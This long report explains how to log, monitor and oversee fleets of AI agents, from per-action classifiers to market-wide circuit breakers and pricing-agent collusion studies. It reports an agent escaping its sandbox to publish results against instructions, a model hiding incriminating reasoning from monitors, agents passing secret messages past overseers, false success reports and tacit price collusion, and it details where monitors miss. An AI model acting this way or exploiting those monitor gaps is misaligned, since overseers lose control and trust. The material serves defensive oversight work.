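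The chance of a gap in the record grows with each handoff. Suppose investigators have an independent 90% chance of joining the records at each handoff. They could reconstruct a whole chain of five handoffs 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, and a chain of ten 35% of the time. To reconstruct a chain of five 95% of the time, they would need about a 99% chance at each handoff.

In practice, the breaks may have a common cause, such as a company whose log format nobody else can read. If all five handoffs succeeded or failed together, the chain would be complete 90% of the time. Even a broken chain can be useful. If the records stopped at the freight agent, the manufacturer would still know which company to ask.

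### How much to record and for how long

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, keeping and processing the data would become impractically expensive. They do not give figures for logging, but a rough estimate suggests that storage costs far less than processing.

In this example, the bank takes on 5,000 clients a day. In the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, giving a model a whole Magentic-One log at once used about 17,100 tokens, and checking a log step by step used about 87,700. At roughly four bytes per token, 17,100 tokens is about 68 kilobytes of text. Keeping the full input to every model call takes much more space, because each call usually repeats the conversation so far. Over 50 steps of equal length, the inputs add up to about 25 times the size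 of the log. The table uses assumed prices of $0.02 per gigabyte per month for storage and $5 per million tokens for a model.

| Task | Amount per year | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store each message once | 125 gigabytes | $30 |
| Store the full input to every call | 3.1 terabytes | $750 |
| Have a model read every log once | 31 billion tokens | $156,000 |
| Have a model check every log step by step | 160 billion tokens | $800,000 |

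The storage costs are for keeping one year of logs. Real costs could be considerably higher, because making logs searchable costs more than storing them, and agents that use a web browser may also produce screenshots. But storage would have to be about 200 times as expensive to match the cost of having a model read each log once. Srikumar and Nguyen's concern is therefore more convincing for processing logs than for keeping them. A bank could store every log and pay to analyse only those it had a reason to examine.

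Sampling reduces both burdens. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies may record one packet of data in every thousand. This works for measuring traffic, but sampling individual log entries this way would ruin a trace. The chance of keeping all eight entries from the pump order would be practically zero. An organisation should instead sample whole tasks, deciding at the start of each task whether to record it and passing that decision to every sub-agent.

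Even then, a sample of one task in a thousand would almost certainly miss the order that went wrong. Sampling helps estimate how often agents fail, but not explain a particular complaint. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the level of monitoring to the risk, with more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. An organisation could also record everything for a short time and then keep only tasks that involved a payment, an error or a complaint. But it would lose records of failures that looked like successes at the time, such as the pump order, which seemed correct until someone counted the pumps.

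Shortening the logs also saves space, but *CoLFA* (2026) warns that compressing or filtering them may remove details needed to find the cause. An organisation that deleted the content after a month and kept only the list of agents and actions could probably still tell which agent placed an order, but it might no longer be able to tell why.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that keeping logs for a month is often not enough. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case at least six weeks after the event, and needed months of old transcripts to find earlier unauthorised communication between agents. The law sets minimum retention periods for some systems. Beyond those minimums, companies have little reason to delete records early because storage is cheap, though privacy may be a reason.

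### Reading the combined record

A complete record is useful only if someone can understand it. The three specialists who labelled the Who&When logs spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and most of those logs were short. If 1% of the bank's 5,000 daily tasks failed, investigating them at the same speed would take about 23 hours of work a day.

The amount of text is only part of the difficulty. Reid and colleagues point out that the behaviour of the whole system can be hard to follow even when each agent's log is readable, because the reasoning behind a decision is spread across several agents. They recommend that every handoff include a short summary in a fixed format, stating the sender, the recipient, the task, its objective and the relevant context. A reviewer could then follow the pump order through these summaries before opening any full messages.

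They also suggest a diagram of how information moves between agents, and tools such as Docent, which can search, group and summarise large numbers of transcripts. In the pump order example, a diagram that included shared files would show information passing from the search agent to the negotiator, which the parent identifiers don't record. *CoEvo-RSI* uses a similar approach for AI investigators, giving the model only a list of steps and agents at first and requiring it to request the full content of any step.

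Organisations can test whether these tools help. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a sample of completed tasks and asking them to explain what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation can then measure how accurate the explanations are, how long they take, how many handoffs the reviewers miss and how confident they feel.

Better tools cannot fully solve the problem if agents' writing becomes hard to understand. Reid and colleagues note that agents may coordinate more efficiently in compressed language that people cannot read. They also note that the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning. A deployer can require agents to add a plain explanation to each handoff, but the explanation may not match the reasoning that led to the action.

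## Checking actions as they happen

Real-time monitoring is the automated checking of an agent's actions as they happen. If an agent places a wrong order for pumps, monitoring gives someone a chance to stop the order before the supplier ships anything, whereas a log only helps people understand the mistake afterward. Software has to do most of the checking because agents act too quickly and too often for people to look at every step. The main difficulty is that harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

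### One order through a monitor

In the pump example, the negotiator misread a note and ordered 400 pairs of pumps when the employee wanted 400 pumps. A monitor could have handled that order in four steps:

1. Capture: the negotiator's model writes a request to place the order. The harness holds the request and sends a copy to the monitor.
2. Rule check: ordinary software compares the request with fixed limits. The supplier is on the approved list and $56,000 is below the $60,000 limit, so the order passes.
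3. Model-based check: a language model compares the order with the employee's instruction. It may detect that 400 pairs makes 800 pumps.
4. Decision: the monitor allows the order, pauses it until someone confirms the quantity, blocks it and tells the negotiator why, or escalates it to a person who can stop the whole job.

The third step depends on the monitor having the employee's original request. The negotiator got its task from the purchasing agent, so a monitor that saw only the negotiator's session would treat the purchasing agent's message as the user's instruction. If the purchasing agent had made the mistake and asked for 400 pairs, the order would have looked correct to that monitor.

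Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, deals with this problem. In auto mode, a classifier (here, a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) replaces most requests for the user's approval. When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the classifier first checks whether the user asked for that work, and can block the handoff. The sub-agent's actions then go through the same checks as its parent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of the sub-agent's actions, in case a malicious web page or file changed its behaviour partway through. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

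Auto mode lets the agent read files without a check by the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside the project unchecked, since developers can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents. It applies more than twenty rules, including bans on mass deletion and on sending internal data outside the company.

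The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This leaves the classifier with less information for judging an action. In the pump order, such a classifier could compare "400 pairs" with "400 pumps", but without the supplier's note it could not determine where the pairs came from.

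### Checking without keeping records

A monitor can check an order, return its decision and delete its copy. Chan and colleagues compare this with a messaging app whose filter removes harmful messages without keeping a history of the chat. This matters to businesses that do not want a deployer to store their trade secrets. Some cloud providers offer these customers no-logging terms that still allow real-time monitoring for abuse. Such terms can also permit brief logging. Google's allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024.

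A deployer that keeps no record of its agents' actions cannot look later for harmful ones the monitor missed. Recording only the actions that raised an alert would help it count false alarms but not find the harmful actions that raised none.

Because the monitor has to decide at once, Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as limits on an agent's tools, caps on its use of a service and bans on sending out sensitive information. They also suggest flagging actions that are not harmful in themselves but would make a failure worse, such as making a very large payment or starting many sub-agents. The deployer could pause the activity until the user confirms it, as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

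A monitor has much less evidence to act on when harms are slow or widely spread. Each rejection by a biased hiring agent may look reasonable on its own, and there may be no point at which an alert makes sense. Price collusion may be visible only in the combined actions of many agents.

### From single actions to sequences

Even within one session, a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internally used model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub because the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for that. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

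After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far in the session. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is working around a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company rated all the misses as low in severity. It gives no rates, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so its low severity rating partly reflects luck. The test supports checking sequences of actions, but it does not show how reliably a monitor can check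 them.

Checking sequences also takes more computing. A monitor that rereads the whole session after each step repeats earlier material, as does a log that keeps the full input to every model call. Over a 50-step session, it reads about 25 times the session's length. If it rereads only after every tenth step, it reads three times the length, but nine more actions may follow a harmful one before the monitor reaches it. A deployer could run a quick check before each action and a slower check of the sequence at intervals. The sequence monitor has to keep the session while the work lasts, but can delete it afterwards.

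### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a deployer's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The deployer's monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9.9 of the ten harmful actions but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is for a harmful action.

Because of the base-rate problem, even a monitor that is right 99% of the time about both harmful and harmless actions will raise mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare enough. If there are 100,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, the monitor will wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless actions for each harmful one it catches.

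If a second check on the flagged actions is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it would clear 99% of the false alarms, leaving about 100, and keep 9.8 of the real ones. The table is based on an assumed five minutes of human review per alert. The last row shows the case where the second check repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms.

| Arrangement | Alerts per day | Real alerts | Review time per day |
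|---|---|---|---|
| One check | About 10,010 | 9.9 | 834 hours |
| Two independent checks | About 110 | 9.8 | 9 hours |
| Two checks with shared errors | About 2,010 | 9.8 | 167 hours |

The deployer would need more than 100 full-time reviewers with a single check, just over one with two independent checks, and about 21 if the two checks shared some errors. Five minutes per alert may also be too low an estimate. Specialists needed 27 minutes per case to diagnose failures in the Who&When logs. At that rate, reviewing even 110 alerts a day would take 49 hours.

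Independence is a strong assumption, because some harmless actions look dangerous. Any checker that doesn't know a large folder holds test data may flag a command to delete it. Auto mode's two stages run the same model on the same input, except for the last instruction. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons through the actions the first one flagged. On harmless actions, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second brought it down to 0.4%, so the second stage repeated about 5% of the first one's false alarms. These figures can't show whether the errors were independent, because the second stage never checks the actions that the first allows.

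A second stage can also dismiss a real alert. Auto mode's first stage missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions, but the two stages together missed 17%. The second stage more than doubled the misses, whereas in the idealised example a second check added almost none.

Checkers are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters for dangerous conversations, found that a probe reading a model's internal activity and a separate classifier reading the text each picked up signals the other missed.

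### What tests of agent monitors have found

Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, but it measured misses on only 52 dangerous actions because few real examples existed. With a sample this small, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified what was dangerous about the action but treated something the user had said as permission.

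Auto mode did much worse when Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the agent 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. It missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues do not dispute Anthropic's figures and attribute the difference between the two sets of results to the different workload. The two results suggest that a monitor's accuracy in ordinary use is a poor predictor of its accuracy when instructions are vague.

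Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. In a separate study, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple statistical detector for false success, where an agent reports a task as finished when it isn't. When it flagged 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of the false successes, while the best language-model judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's alerts were correct, but only because false success was common, at about 7% of runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research in which monitors that apply formal rules to recorded traces caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

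| Monitor and test | Problem cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's own sessions | 83% | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks from Ji and colleagues | 19% | 31.9% of harmless actions the classifier checked |
| Auto mode, planted commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Detector for false success | 72% | Half of all alerts |
| Formal monitors on recorded traces | Most attacks | 29.3% of harmless runs |

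The last column mixes different measures, which can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. For example, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action is worse than one of 29.3% per run if a harmless job takes 200 actions and the errors are independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

Field data are scarce partly because failures are rare. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a monitor that checked a working agent system once a day. It raised no alerts in 12 days, so there was no way to calculate what share of its alerts were correct. The result showed only that the monitor had not produced a large number of false alarms. People had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier failures in the same system, so a daily check could still be an improvement if it works.

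### What checking costs

Using a second language model to judge each of an agent's steps can cost more than running the agent, according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). The paper tests cheaper monitors that take microseconds per step and learn what healthy runs look like from simple measurements, such as the model's uncertainty and the type of action. But even an improved version detected only 59% of the cases in which corrupted content had entered the agent's work.

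Rules that take very little compute can do worse than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that typically took seven millionths of a second per task. One of its rules flagged answers containing a number that appeared in none of the agent's sources. Agents got 56% of all tasks wrong, but only 24% of the tasks this rule flagged, partly because list numbering and parts of dates also triggered it. A rule that counted repeated tool errors did much better, with 85% of its flags correct.

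Staged checking limits how often a system runs a computationally demanding check. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for help with weapons and similar dangers, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company cut this to about 1%. A probe that reuses the model's internal computations screens every exchange, and a more powerful check examines only those the probe flags. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. In a month of use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

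The saving comes from how few cases reach the second stage. If the first check adds 0.5% to the cost, the second would add 50% when applied to everything, and only 1% of exchanges reach it, the total is 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% = 1%. (These figures are only illustrative.)

Srikumar and Nguyen present this fall in cost as an example for companies that monitor agents. But the classifiers screen conversations for a narrow set of dangers, and agents can do harm in many more ways. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged monitor whose later stages examine an agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitor uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. That figure is probably a better guide to the computing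 power needed to monitor capable agents closely, although an agent that only summarises meetings would need less.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents had described their intentions openly. Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring, however. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection. Fortune (2026) reports that part of Astra's reasoning is not in ordinary language, although OpenAI researchers said that early press coverage of the design had caused undue alarm. OpenAI's findings come mostly from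 tests in which it told the model to avoid its monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The findings are still a reason not to rely on monitoring the reasoning alone. Auto mode does not read the reasoning, so it could stop a harmful action even if the reasoning looked innocent, while a reasoning monitor might catch a harmful plan whose steps look harmless. Since the attack, OpenAI has also extended its monitoring, which it now requires whenever Astra uses tools, both inside the company and in its customer products.

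### When people have to decide

Many systems ask a person to approve risky actions. After many harmless requests, people tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust what a computer recommends. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to pay more attention when reviewing a plan for the whole job.

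Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous actions when they review an agent's permission requests. The study used 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

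Auto mode's 89% comes from the same commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers might have been more careful if they had been protecting their own work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

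Reviewers who handle alerts all day risk burnout. Srikumar and Nguyen report that computer security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of them experience burnout. Some alerts about agents also require specialist judgement, which being quick at sorting alerts doesn't provide. If an agent at a bank turns down a new client, for example, a reviewer may have to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

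A deployer can limit how many alerts each reviewer handles so that they have time to investigate. With 110 alerts a day and a limit of 40 per person, it would need three reviewers, although the estimate of five minutes per alert suggests little more than one. The deployer also needs a rule for alerts that exceed the limit. Letting those actions proceed would defeat the purpose of review on busy days, so keeping risky actions on hold would be safer.

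Planted test cases can show whether the reviewers are still paying attention. The deployer adds fake alerts with known answers, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray screens. If a team received 25 fake alerts in a week and caught 20, its true catch rate would plausibly be between about 60% and 90%. Real alerts alone could not show the catch rate, because nobody knows how many real problems the reviewers dismissed.

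Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. At OpenAI, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes of receiving it. The company aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, so an agent could keep working for an hour after detection. At one action every ten seconds, it would take 360 actions in that time. This process can limit an attack that lasts for days, but it is too slow to stop a single bad payment.

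### Pausing one sub-agent

Stopping an action can cause problems, especially when other agents depend on it. Suppose the monitor pauses the negotiator until the employee confirms the number of pumps, but the employee has gone home. The supplier's offer may expire overnight. Any credential the freight agent already has will run out after four hours. The search agent may keep looking for suppliers and running up costs, although nobody needs the results.

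The purchasing agent might also treat the silence as a failure and start a second negotiator. If the employee then approved the first order, the manufacturer could end up with two orders. The monitor should therefore tell the purchasing agent that the negotiator is paused and why, and the purchasing agent should hold any work that depends on the order. The contract checker could continue, because its work will be useful whatever the quantity.

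Blocking an action without pausing the sub-agent avoids some of these problems. When auto mode blocks something, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. Anthropic says that a false alarm usually means only one more attempt. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million actions a day would produce 4,000 mistaken blocks, but most would never reach a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the session.

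Another option is to let an action run and undo it if a check rejects it. The experimental set-up in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this with a coding agent's commands, and returns the reason for any rejection to the agent. This works well for changes to files, but it would not work for the pump order once the supplier had received it, since the manufacturer could then only ask to cancel. Orders, payments and messages to outsiders therefore need to be checked first, even if that slows the agent.

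## Detecting patterns across many agents

Checking each order before it goes out does not help if every order is acceptable and the harm comes from the total. Suppose a factory fire makes a type of pump controller scarce, and 1,000 companies' purchasing agents each order one for $5,000 within the same minute. Every company has a person review purchases above $10,000, so nobody reviews any of these, and each company's log contains a single ordinary purchase. Together the orders total $5 million. If suppliers had only 300 controllers left, 700 companies have orders that nobody can fill, and one of them may be a hospital that needed a controller urgently.

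Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. An organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern they are part of. Population-level monitoring tries to close the gap by combining data from many agents. Even if one software firm ran all 1,000 agents and held every record, a monitor that checked the orders one at a time would still approve them all.

### From reports to a pause

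For environments that several organisations share, Reid and colleagues recommend pooling data and using it to trigger circuit breakers, which are automatic pauses or limits on activity. For the controllers, such a system could work as follows:

1. Agreement: the companies settle what to report, such as the number and value of orders for each type of product.
2. Reporting: every ten seconds, software at each company sends its totals to a shared operator.
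3. Combination: the operator adds the totals together. No company sees another's figures.
4. Comparison: controllers normally sell at 20 a minute. The operator has set an alert at 100 a minute and a pause at 400.
5. Response: the operator slows or stops orders for controllers until people have found out what is happening.

Speed is a problem even in this simple case. If the 1,000 orders arrive evenly over the minute, the first reports cover about 167 of them, which is well above the threshold. But if the operator needs another ten seconds to add up the reports and announce a pause, about 333 orders will have gone through by then and the 300 controllers will be gone. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. With a one-minute delay, all the orders would still be pending when the pause arrived. Every ordinary purchase would also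 take a minute longer, which hardly matters for pumps but would be unacceptable in share trading.

False alarms are common here too. A marketplace that checks 10,000 types of product every minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. If chance alone pushed a product over its threshold in one of every 100,000 checks, the operator would receive 144 false alarms a day.

The operator does not need data from every company to notice a surge. If 30% of the companies took part and were typical of the rest, the operator would see about 300 orders instead of the usual six, which is still 50 times the normal rate. Price coordination is harder to detect with partial data, because it may involve only two sellers. If each seller had an independent 60% chance of taking part, the operator would have data from both only 36% of the time. Sellers with something to hide would also be less likely to join.

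### What to measure

No single indicator covers every kind of failure. The table lists four candidates, with likely gaps and false alarms inferred from how each one works.

| Indicator | Could reveal | Would miss | Would wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated price moves | Sellers' agents keeping prices high | High prices that stay flat, or sellers that move in opposite directions | Sellers passing on the same rise in costs |
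| Mass switching between suppliers | Buyers' agents all reacting to one signal | Switching spread over weeks or several platforms | A supplier's outage or a much better offer |
| Growth in the number of sub-agents | Agents multiplying out of control | Existing agents taking work from each other, as in the Hugging Face attack | A large but legitimate job |
| Unusual message traffic | Agents organising, or passing on malicious instructions | Coordination through prices, or messages hidden in ordinary text | A software update that makes agents retry failed requests |

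Agents may be able to send each other messages that an overseer doesn't notice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time in passing secret messages to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The researchers had told one of the models to hide a message, so the result shows ability, not how often agents would do this unprompted.

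An operator could also map which agents interact and look for groups that are becoming unusually close. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends this as a way to notice a group that can solve problems no member could solve alone. It also acknowledges that such mapping is difficult because people can delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can create sub-agents to act for them. A map that treated each copy as a new agent would lose track of the group.

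The right response depends on the indicator. A surge in orders may justify an immediate pause, but parallel prices have too many innocent explanations to justify one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how electricity regulators deal with this. They routinely screen bids and prices for warning signs, such as prices that bunch together or several generators holding back capacity at once, and use the results only to choose which cases to examine in depth.

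Agents may learn to evade whatever an operator measures, but evasion can make them less harmful. Hammond and colleagues cite research on spoofing, which means misleading other traders about the state of a market. A trading program could keep adapting its spoofing to escape improved detectors, but the disguised spoofing was less effective.

### Experiments on pricing agents

The best evidence that harmful patterns arise between agents concerns prices. Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $14 that day, but its rival cuts its price too and both earn $6 a day from then on. The seller that undercut gains $4 once and loses $4 on every later day. A seller that values a dollar tomorrow at 50 cents or more today therefore does at least as well by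 keeping its price high.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents behave this way. Agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, set prices over many rounds. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers varied how far ahead they told each agent to look, what it knew about its rivals' past prices, and who it competed against. They compared the results with the competitive price, the one sellers would choose if they met only once.

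| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
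| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or data weakened the coordination, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Sellers that use different models could therefore still end up with high prices.

Five sellers came close to competing normally in these tests, but a monitor could not safely ignore all markets of that size. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The leading firms held back output, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level.

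Small deployment choices can also decide whether pricing agents keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which sellers offer an identical product and the cheapest one gets every sale. Most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language-model agents kept prices high when they received the full history of their rivals' prices and chose one price each round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents received a summary of their own results and updated a range of prices only every 25 rounds. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine how a company deploys a pricing agent, as well as the agent's model and prompts.

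When the two designs were mixed, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly sold just below it. Both prices could stay above cost without moving together, so a monitor that looked only for parallel price changes might miss the pattern.

Reading the agents' reasoning does not solve the problem either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices still priced above the competitive level. An agent can describe its pricing accurately, never mention an agreement, and still take part in a pattern that harms buyers.

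These results support monitoring the prices themselves, which Keppo and colleagues call the only feasible approach at present. But researchers can calculate the competitive price because they designed the market. The operator of a real marketplace does not know sellers' costs or exactly how demand responds to prices, so it cannot easily tell whether a price is 22% too high.

Petrol is an exception, because wholesale prices give a good idea of stations' costs. German stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Reid and colleagues, citing the same researchers, give a rise of about 36% in markets with two or three stations, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where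 every local competitor had adopted an algorithm. None of these algorithms was a language model, but the case shows that software can raise prices in a real market without anyone arranging the increase.

Agents can also compete too hard. In the simulated marketplace of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language-model sellers undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Buyers would welcome this at first, but it could drive sellers out of business, and a monitor that only checked for high prices would miss the problem.

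### Crowds, herds and shared resources

Many agents may also cause trouble simply by reacting in the same way. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurance market in which many customers use shopping agents. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it. The insurer raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. No agent has made a mistake, but the insurers can no longer plan for how many customers they will have.

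Experiments on such effects have had mixed results. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated trading in a single asset and gradually replaced random traders with agents that all used one family of models. For all three model families tested, the price followed the asset's underlying value more closely as the number of agents grew. Agents that behave alike therefore do not necessarily make a market unstable. However, this was a lenient comparison, because random traders ignore an asset's value. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compared agents with people instead, and found that markets of agents were worse at reaching the competitive price. Neither experiment produced a crash, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes crashes caused by agents with similar strategies only as "mechanistically plausible".

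Stronger evidence shows that agents overuse shared resources. In GovSim, a set of simulations, language-model agents draw on a limited resource such as a fishery. In most rounds they exhausted it quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. A company's agents could do the same with a shared daily allowance of requests. An operator can prevent this by giving each agent a quota, which requires only counting what each one uses.

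### How far simulations carry over

Keppo and colleagues note that companies began using language models to set prices too recently for large-scale public data to exist. For now, nearly all the evidence about such agents comes from simulations, which differ from real markets in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Simulated sellers are often near-copies of each other that compete for hundreds of rounds in a market nobody else can enter. Real companies differ in their goals, data and software, and such differences tended to reduce prices in the experiments. Some companies also keep people involved. Bichler and colleagues mention commercial designs in which an agent prepares a price change and a person approves it. The approval step slows any feedback loop, but a person who sees that high prices are profitable has little reason to object.

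On the other hand, researchers assign set-ups to their agents, whereas companies choose their own and tend to keep whatever earns the most. If one way of deploying an agent leads to higher prices, sellers could all gradually adopt it without knowing why it works. The simulations therefore give good reason to watch markets where a few sellers use pricing agents, but they cannot show how many such markets already have a problem.

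Moltbook, the social network for agents, allows observers to study a large population outside the laboratory. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found statistical patterns there that also appear in human groups, such as very uneven activity, with a few values far larger than the rest. This suggests that an observer can measure the behaviour of a large group of agents without examining the internal workings of any of them. But one person may run many of Moltbook's agents, so some of what looks like collective behaviour may only be those agents following the same instructions.

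### What financial markets built

Stock markets have dealt with fast, interacting programs for longer than any other field. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not find that they caused it. According to the official investigation, these programs traded about 27,000 futures contracts in one 14-second period but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. They were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. A futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

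The two regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, needed almost five months to publish their account, partly because they had to piece together records from many sources. American regulators adopted three kinds of measure that bear on agents:

| Measure | How it works | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Trading in a share stops for a few minutes after a sharp move; the whole market stops if a main index falls by 7% | First pauses for single shares about five weeks after the crash; revised market-wide rules in 2013 |
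| Large-trader reporting | Anyone who trades $20 million or two million shares in a day registers and receives an identification number | Rule adopted in 2011 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | One database of orders and trades in American shares and options | Ordered in 2012; brokers began reporting in 2020; estimated in 2016 at $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year |

The audit trail took eight years to introduce, compared with five weeks for circuit breakers. A circuit breaker needs only the price, which exchanges already publish. The audit trail needs every firm to record every order in the same way, and the exchanges had to replace the first contractor they hired to build it. Brokers normally send in their data by the following morning, so the audit trail helps investigators explain a crash but cannot stop one. A marketplace for agents could likewise introduce simple pauses long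 before anyone agreed on a full shared record.

Large-trader reporting would be less useful against the rush for pump controllers, because it singles out big participants and each of the 1,000 buyers spent only $5,000. If one company secretly ran all 1,000 agents, the reporting would help, provided someone had linked the agents to that company.

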